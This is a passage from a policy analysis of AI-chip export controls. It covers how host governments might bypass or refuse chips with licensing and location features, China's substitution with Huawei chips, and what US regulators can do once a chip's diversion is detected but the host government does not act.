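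The case for delay is convincing when applied to smugglers and most private operators, who rarely have a suitable laboratory and need to earn money from the chips soon. Even a few months without a working license could ruin a cloud company that had borrowed to buy its servers.

This argument is less convincing for governments, because the delay starts when the host's engineers get their first chip, not when BIS stops issuing licenses. If they need two years to bypass the license requirement and BIS cuts off the cluster 18 months after delivery, the chips will be out of use for only six months. A government that bought a few samples through a reseller before the main order arrived could have a bypass ready on the day of the cutoff.

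The host could also keep its success secret by continuing to load each new license, so BIS would still believe it could stop the chips. Ansari warns that controls designed without regard to determined attackers can create a false sense of security. In this case, BIS could approve a larger sale than it otherwise would because it was counting on a cut-off that no longer worked.

Changing the security design with each generation of chips would help, since a method that defeated older chips might not work on newer ones. It would also help if independent experts regularly tried to break the chips' security and reported the results to BIS before it approved a sale. Until such tests exist, BIS has good reason to want these security features in new chips, but little reason to approve more chips for a hostile host because of them. When deciding how many to allow, it could assume that the host will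 eventually control every one.

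## How host states refuse or replace governed chips

Breaking a chip's controls takes a laboratory and possibly years of work. A government that can do without the chips can more easily keep them out of the country. China has gone furthest in doing this. Its officials were pressing companies to avoid American AI chips before any law required such chips to have tracking or licensing features.

### The backdoor inquiry

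On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker AI chip sold specifically in China. The regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) read as a reference to the Chip Security Act. It also said US experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

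Nvidia denied this. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hidden controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company does accept monitoring software that the customer installs and controls. Fleet Intelligence met that standard while it was optional, but meets it less clearly now that Nvidia is making it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

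Sales of the H20 were already far below Nvidia's hopes. In August 2025, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* puts actual sales at about $50 million. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to an earnings-call transcript reposted by Climateer Investing (2025). She did not say how much of the shortfall came from the backdoor inquiry.

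Chinese officials also discouraged the country's large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that new data centers with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. Its two unnamed sources said regulators had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

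China's guidance barring foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers could affect much of the market, because most Chinese data centers have received some state money. But the sources cited in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. One said a private company had already put a project in the northwest on hold.

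### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese officials responded by asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would want. The officials also considered tying imports to purchases of domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

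US regulators then required Chinese buyers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reports. Read strictly, the two rules meant that a Chinese company could not use an H200 anywhere. BIS also required independent testing of the chips in the United States before shipment, which could worry a government that feared tampering.

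Beijing later loosened its position slightly. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told several companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models (inference).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is 60 times the number of chips in the example cluster. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

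Nvidia's accounts also show small sales to China. In August 2026, the company said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard, and Nvidia (2026) assumed none in its forecast for the next quarter. In that quarter, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China, about 2 percent of its total revenue, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cautions that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. Even if all of that revenue came from chips priced at $25,000 each, Nvidia would have sold only 96,000 of them.

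On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, but American scrutiny of the company's business in China had been increasing. Low sales after that date are therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept the chips.

### What China can make instead

Huawei is China's most prominent AI chip maker. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

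The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute. The range is wide, but it puts Huawei at only 0.9 to 2.3 percent of American output.

Much of the uncertainty concerns high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified it as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips. More than a year later, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it, so outsiders cannot easily check how many chips it can finish.

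Smuggled memory might not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. By then, the weaker performance of each chip would also be limiting Huawei.

Rising prices suggest that the shortage is real. Chinese AI chips became 20 to 50 percent more expensive in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000).

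Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. These developers could train on domestic chips at a higher cost, but the leading ones, including DeepSeek, still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese hardware mainly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia.

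China can therefore replace some American chips, but it has less computing power as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors strict export controls, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If a compute rule is meant to limit China's total computing power, Beijing's refusal of those chips helps enforce it. But BIS cannot use Nvidia's records to check Chinese-made chips.

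### Do controls drive buyers away?

Critics argue that built-in controls are self-defeating because, if foreign governments distrust chips that report their location, customers may switch to Huawei, and the United States would lose both the sales and the location data. While he ran Nvidia, Jensen Huang made the related argument that America benefits when China's AI industry depends on American hardware.

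Nvidia's sales in China do not settle the matter. Asianet Newsable gives these figures, which include Hong Kong:

| Year | Nvidia's revenue from China | Share of its total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26 percent |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5 percent |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17 percent |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13 percent |
| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6 percent |

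China's share of Nvidia's revenue was falling well before the tracking bill of May 2025. But Nvidia's revenue from China tripled between 2022 and 2024, so much of the fall in share came from faster growth elsewhere. Its data center sales in China collapsed later, when American restrictions, the backdoor inquiry and Beijing's support for domestic chips were all affecting them.

One reply to the critics is that a chip that reports its location differs from one that someone can switch off. Transformer points out that timing-based location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The distinction is technically sound, but it has not reassured China's regulator, which raised tracking and remote shutdown in the same complaint.

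Another reply is that chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. Trade records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

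Buyers also pay a large premium. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers evidently still wanted the chips despite official warnings about backdoors.

This evidence supports conclusions about chips with weak or optional tracking, but not about chips with operating licenses, because none of the smuggled chips is known to have needed a license renewal to keep running. A smuggler could hardly charge $900,000 for a server that would stop working within a week, so licenses could reduce smuggling by deterring buyers.

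Chinese companies' other choices suggest that fear of foreign control is not their main motive. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by ServerNews. A cloud provider can close an account whatever features its chips have, so these customers already accept a considerable risk of being cut off.

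Beijing's motives are harder to separate. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to maintain demand for domestic chips through procurement rules regardless of American policy. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, also thinks China refused the H200 largely to develop its own industry, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits this explanation, since domestic chips are more competitive there. But it also fits a fear of remote shutdown, because a shutdown would interrupt services that people use every day, while stopping a training run would mostly waste time and money.

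The cleanest test would be to offer the same chip at the same price with and without a control, in a country that allowed both. Nvidia's new tracking requirement may come close, because it applies to specialized cloud companies outside the United States but apparently not to every other buyer in the same countries. If those companies' Nvidia orders fell relative to other buyers' orders, and they bought more from Huawei, the critics would have much better evidence. Southeast Asia would be a poor place to make this comparison because BIS tightened its license rules there in the same month.

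### Hosts without a chip industry

Most governments in the Gulf and Southeast Asia cannot copy China's approach because they have no domestic maker of advanced AI chips, but they still have reason to dislike a foreign off switch. Nvidia lists air-traffic radar and city traffic management among the uses of its GPUs, and a country that ran such services on licensed chips would need continued US permission to operate them. An explicit US promise to use the switch only against export violations would help, but the host could not enforce it in any court. Host governments might also remember Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that lost its Microsoft services over European sanctions.

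The obvious alternative supplier is Huawei. Suppose a host wants to replace the example cluster with Ascend 950PR chips, and each has half the computing power of an H100. It would need 20,000 of them:

20,000 × $12,000 = $240 million

At domestic Chinese prices, this is close to the $250 million assumed earlier for the H100s, so money might not be the main obstacle. A cluster with the example's 158 million TPP would take about 2 to 5 percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, if a B300-equivalent counts as 54,000 TPP. Beijing could probably spare that much for a government it wanted to befriend.

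It could not do the same for a whole region. If each of Malaysia's 62 unopened data center projects needed a cluster the size of the example, they would require 9.8 billion TPP, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's entire output for the year:

160,000 × 54,000 = 8.64 billion TPP

BIS has also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating American export rules. A host's threat to switch suppliers is therefore believable for one important cluster but much less so for a national building program. The threat also puts little immediate pressure on Nvidia. Kress said accumulated demand would keep November's export restrictions from affecting the company's overall revenue, which suggests Nvidia could sell refused chips to someone else.

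A host with few alternatives might accept licensed chips for large training jobs while keeping essential services on chips that need no renewal. In the example cluster, BIS could leave 750 of the 10,000 chips outside the licensing system, which would keep the exempt group just below 12 million TPP. The host could then keep its traffic control or hospital records running during any dispute with Washington. BIS would still depend on inspections or reports from the host to make sure that the operator did not combine exempt chips from several sites.

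## What follows when evidence exists but the host will not act

Suppose 800 chips have left the example cluster and one of them is now running in Shenzhen. A trusted server in Hong Kong sends that chip a challenge and gets a signed reply 2 milliseconds later. A reply that fast must have come from within 300 km of Hong Kong, but the chip's approved site is 2,000 km away. BIS sends this evidence to the host government, which does nothing.

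### What the record proves

The signature shows that the reply came from something holding the chip's secret key, and the short delay shows roughly where it was. For the other 799 chips, BIS has only unanswered challenges, which could have innocent causes. Smugglers who know about location checks will keep their chips offline, so replies from the wrong place will mostly come from careless buyers.

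The operator could claim that someone copied the key and that the real chip never moved. BIS could test this by challenging the approved site and Shenzhen at the same time. Fast replies with the same key from both places, 2,000 km apart, would prove that a copy exists. If a reply comes only from Shenzhen, diversion is more likely, although the operator could be keeping the original chip offline.

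The record does not show who moved the chip or what it has computed since. The operator may have sold it, an employee may have stolen it, or a ministry may have taken it. To connect the chip to particular people, BIS would still need shipping papers, payment records or a witness.

A location check can miss a violation when the chips are rented. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If the chips in Thailand were at their approved site, they would have passed attestation and a location check. Only customer records, network traffic or a source inside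 one of the companies could show that Moonshot was using them.

Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with it. By November, at least one account had dropped the word "likely". In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model. An accusation that outsiders cannot check can come to seem more certain without new evidence.

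### Showing the evidence to others

Japan, for example, could check the signature itself but would have to trust BIS about the timing, because the signature does not cover when the reply arrived. A reply that took 26 milliseconds, long enough to have come from Singapore, would carry an equally valid signature. The best remedy is for another government to repeat the test from its own server while the chip is still online.

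BIS can share the challenge, the reply and the public key without revealing why it suspected that chip. Nvidia's sales file is more sensitive, since it may contain prices and the names of other customers. An independent auditor could read the file and confirm only which site BIS had approved.

BIS needs only "reasonable cause" to add the server's operator to the Entity List, so it could do so long before prosecutors could convict anyone. A criminal court would require much more. Defense lawyers could demand the server's logs and question Nvidia's engineers about how the company protects its keys. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets an American judge accept a summary in place of classified evidence, but only if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defense.

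### Measures against the operator

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Legal basis | Effect on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the operator | Record-keeping duties in the export rules | None |
| Refusal of new licenses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None |
| Loss of support and spare parts | Ban on servicing items involved in a violation | Gradual loss as parts fail |
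| Entity listing | Export rules, on "reasonable cause" | Gradual loss as parts fail |
| Denial order | Export rules, after a violation or to prevent an imminent one | Gradual loss, perhaps faster if other suppliers withdraw |
| Import restrictions on the host | Trade law | None |
| Criminal charges | Export Control Reform Act | None, unless the accused manager gives in |
| Disabling the chips | Terms of the sale or export license | They stop, if the feature works |

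The easiest step is to question the people involved. American agents, for example, interviewed a Megaspeed executive in Singapore in June 2025, long before BIS listed the company. But questioning warns the operator, who may then disconnect the remaining chips or destroy records. Before contacting anyone at the data center, BIS would do better to collect the signed replies and ask an ally to repeat the test.

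Refusing new licenses puts more pressure on the operator, and BIS can extend license requirements quickly. The Commerce Department cited the 2018 act when it imposed the November 2026 rule without prior notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule singled out five countries, including Thailand, where Moonshot allegedly used the GB300s.

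BIS can also limit sales without stopping them. Its January 2026 policy for China caps an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. A similar cap could reduce supply to a host that ignored evidence, while leaving some supply that BIS could still cut off later.

The main cost of refusing licenses is lost sales, and restricted customers may simply rent elsewhere. Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If these were B200s, one such cluster would be 24 times the limit in the remote-access rule:

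8,000 × 36,000 = 288 million TPP

The European operator would now need a license, but a front company could hide Moonshot's involvement, and BIS would have to start its investigation again in another country.

Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia had told data centers not to rent more than 49 percent of their capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia may have been trying to keep its customers below the older 50 percent test, which BIS now says has applied since October 2023. A supplier's private limit can thus provide some enforcement in a country whose government provides none, but 49 percent of the example cluster is still 4,900 chips, more than six times the new limit.

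The export rules provide a firmer legal basis for ending support than a warranty dispute would. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to service an item if they know a violation involving it has occurred. If BIS gave Nvidia the serial numbers of the 800 missing chips, Nvidia could not lawfully repair them. BIS would need separate grounds to stop support for the 9,200 that never moved.

Cutting off a customer can backfire, as Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy showed. Withholding security updates from a data center would also expose its lawful tenants to attack, and other foreign customers might look for suppliers outside the United States.

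An Entity listing can cost American sellers a lot of business. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion, according to Johnson. Chinese retaliation would also hurt host countries and American allies. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned of disruption to global semiconductor supply chains after the November rule.

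A denial order is broader than an Entity listing. It usually bars a company from any dealings in goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, while exporters can still apply for a license to supply a company on the Entity List. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for 180 days and renew it.

The best-known case is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had illegally supplied Iran and North Korea. In April 2018, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and barred it from buying American products for seven years. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July after the company paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

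ZTE depended on American parts for products it had yet to build. An operator whose data center is already running could survive a similar order for much longer. The case also suggests that a very severe penalty may be hard to maintain. American suppliers were losing sales, and China had brought up ZTE with the White House during trade talks.

Fines are easier to adjust to the violation. The 2018 act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $40 million for 800 chips at $25,000 each. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), penalties are rising, Congress may raise the maximum, and government training and outreach have slowed. BIS can collect a fine only if the operator has assets within reach of American courts or wants to resume buying American goods.

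### The warning to countries that tolerate evasion

Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will also monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable. Foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion could face Entity listings or temporary export prohibitions. The department can therefore penalize both an operator and its host state on the same evidence.

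But "monitor" and "consider" do not commit the department to anything. The published accounts of the warning contain no test for toleration and no deadline for a reply, whereas blocked end-use checks have two 60-day periods. A host that received the Shenzhen record could not tell how long it had to investigate, or whether opening an inquiry would be enough.

BIS could make the threat more credible by setting out a procedure. It could send the host the evidence, allow 60 days for a response, and name the licenses it would refuse if none came. A host that lacks technical skill could use that time to ask for help. This would help BIS distinguish a government that cannot act from one that will not, though a host could still stall by opening an inquiry and never finishing it.

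A country can also face stricter rules without ignoring any particular violation. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that Brazil has less stringent rules than other countries on disclosing who operates businesses there. This gap in company law makes diversion harder to trace, but calling it tolerance would be unfair unless Brazil had refused to fix it after seeing evidence of the harm.

Import restrictions would need a basis in trade law, possibly Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. BIS must investigate first, which can take up to 270 days. Congress wrote the provision to address harmful imports, so a host could argue that the United States was misusing it to punish poor enforcement of export controls.

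The United States has punished export violations with import bans before. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg Trading helped the Soviet Union obtain machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. In 1988, Congress banned imports from both companies for three years. The ban left most other Japanese and Norwegian trade alone, and Japan had already prosecuted Toshiba Machine. Restricting imports from an entire country because it failed to prosecute would go much further.

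American importers would pay part of the cost, and so would exporters in the host country that have no connection to AI. The host might also retaliate or stop cooperating on matters that Washington values more. These consequences make the threat less believable when the host is an important trading partner and the evidence concerns only 800 chips.

Politics in Washington adds to the uncertainty. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Fedasiuk thinks several departments now feel more able to restrict technology sales to China. A host government has reason to wonder whether that will still be true after the months an import case can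 take.

### What silence means under nuclear safeguards

AI verification researchers often borrow ideas from international nuclear inspections, including the presumption that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide. These ideas work best when a state has agreed to inspections in advance.

A host that never agreed to American chip rules breaks no promise by ignoring a letter from BIS. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence than a refusal by a government that has signed a safeguards agreement. A security assurance could give auditors a right of entry and require the host to answer evidence of diversion. BIS could then treat a missed deadline as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refusals to cooperate, without having to prove what happened to each chip.

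### Arrests and remote shutdown

US prosecutors can charge a manager whose own government will not prosecute. Under the 2018 act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, but US agents usually cannot make an arrest until the accused enters the United States or a country willing to extradite. Sovereign immunity does not normally protect the manager of a commercial data center. The signed record would show that a crime may have occurred, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the manager knew about it.

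A country that arrests someone at an ally's request can put its own citizens at risk. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later, China detained two Canadians and held them for nearly three years. China denied that the cases were connected, but it freed the two men the same day Meng flew home after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors. The risk of similar detentions might make another country reluctant to arrest a data center manager for the United States.

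Disabling the chips would be the most severe response for the operator, because no other response directly ends their use. No government is known to have disabled exported AI chips. If future chips had a license check, BIS could write the conditions for a cut-off into the export license, so that the buyer would accept them before the sale.

A shutdown should require stronger evidence than a refused sale. A company wrongly refused a delivery can receive it later, but a hospital that loses its computers may not be able to undo the harm from the outage. BIS could start by shutting down the 800 missing chips. Nobody has a lawful use for a diverted chip, so this would do little harm to honest customers, while shutting down the other 9,200 would punish tenants for what the operator or a thief did.

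### How quickly a frozen stock loses value

Most of these penalties restrict future supply but leave installed chips running, because those chips already have their firmware and software. Even the cut in supply can start late. According to WilmerHale, when the November rule took effect, BIS let shipments already in transit proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

A cluster that cannot grow still falls behind. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, which is about 2.5 times a year. If the example cluster stays the same size while the leaders keep growing at that rate, its relative size after *t* years is:

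relative size = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

After one year it has 40 percent of its original relative size, and after two years 16 percent. The result is sensitive to the growth rate, which may have changed since the estimate:

| Annual growth of the leading systems | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50 percent | 25 percent | 13 percent |
| 2.5 times | 40 percent | 16 percent | 6 percent |
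| 3 times | 33 percent | 11 percent | 4 percent |

Hardware failures matter much less at first. If 5 percent of the chips also fail each year and the operator cannot replace them, the figure after one year is 38 percent instead of 40.

This decline helps if the rule is meant to keep a rival from training the most advanced models. A developer with a frozen cluster would find it harder each year to match competitors who were still buying chips. This depends on the cutoff holding, since a host that smuggled in enough new chips would fall behind more slowly or not at all.

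The same figures are less reassuring if the concern is what the cluster can do in absolute terms. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would still need only about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds ≈ 290 days

Better methods could make the old chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, the cluster could do in its third year what would have taken 40,000 chips at the start. Running a finished model for surveillance or cyberattacks may not require the newest hardware either. Cutting off the supply of new chips therefore protects only slowly against a dangerous use already under way.

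### Does unpunished detection weaken the rule?

One argument is that proving a violation and then doing nothing is worse than never finding it. Other operators might have assumed that BIS did not know about the missing chips until the Shenzhen record became public, when they would learn that BIS had proof and that the host had faced no penalty. Fedasiuk makes a related point about the November rule, which "is all going to come down to enforcement".

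Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as the chance of detection:

penalty needed = gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance of punishment)

Suppose an operator can earn $35 million a year by renting 2,000 chips to a forbidden customer at $2 per chip per hour. If BIS detects 90 percent of such cases but punishes only a tenth of those it detects, the penalty has to exceed about $390 million to make the rental unprofitable on average. Perfect detection would lower that only to $350 million. Punishing half of the detected cases, with detection still at 90 percent, would lower it to about $78 million. When most cases are already detected, better tracking adds little unless the home state also becomes more willing to act.

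Detecting a violation is useful even without an immediate penalty, because suppliers that know about it have legal duties of their own. If BIS gave every major server maker the serial numbers of the missing chips, none of them could claim ignorance when asked to repair one. BIS could also warn suppliers that further sales to the operator would need a license. Neither step would require the host government's consent.

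BIS can also use the evidence in its license decisions for the five countries, since those decisions already depend partly on the host government's cooperation. A record of 800 missing chips that the host has not answered is far more specific than a general suspicion, and BIS could cite it each time a company in that country applied for a license. The pressure on the host would grow with the number of data centers it still wanted to build.

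Publishing the evidence makes denial harder, especially if another government has repeated the test. A minister who says that every chip is in place would then contradict a measurement that outside experts can check. Banks and foreign customers may ask questions even if the police do not. This would matter little to a government that already has the chips it wants and does little business abroad.

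The argument about weakness is strongest when the home state announces a penalty and then fails to impose it. BIS can avoid some of that damage by threatening only what it is prepared to do. Over 800 missing chips, it can believably threaten to refuse a license for the next delivery, but probably not to ban the host's exports. A host that has seen Washington back down over ZTE would have good reason to wait if threatened with such a ban.
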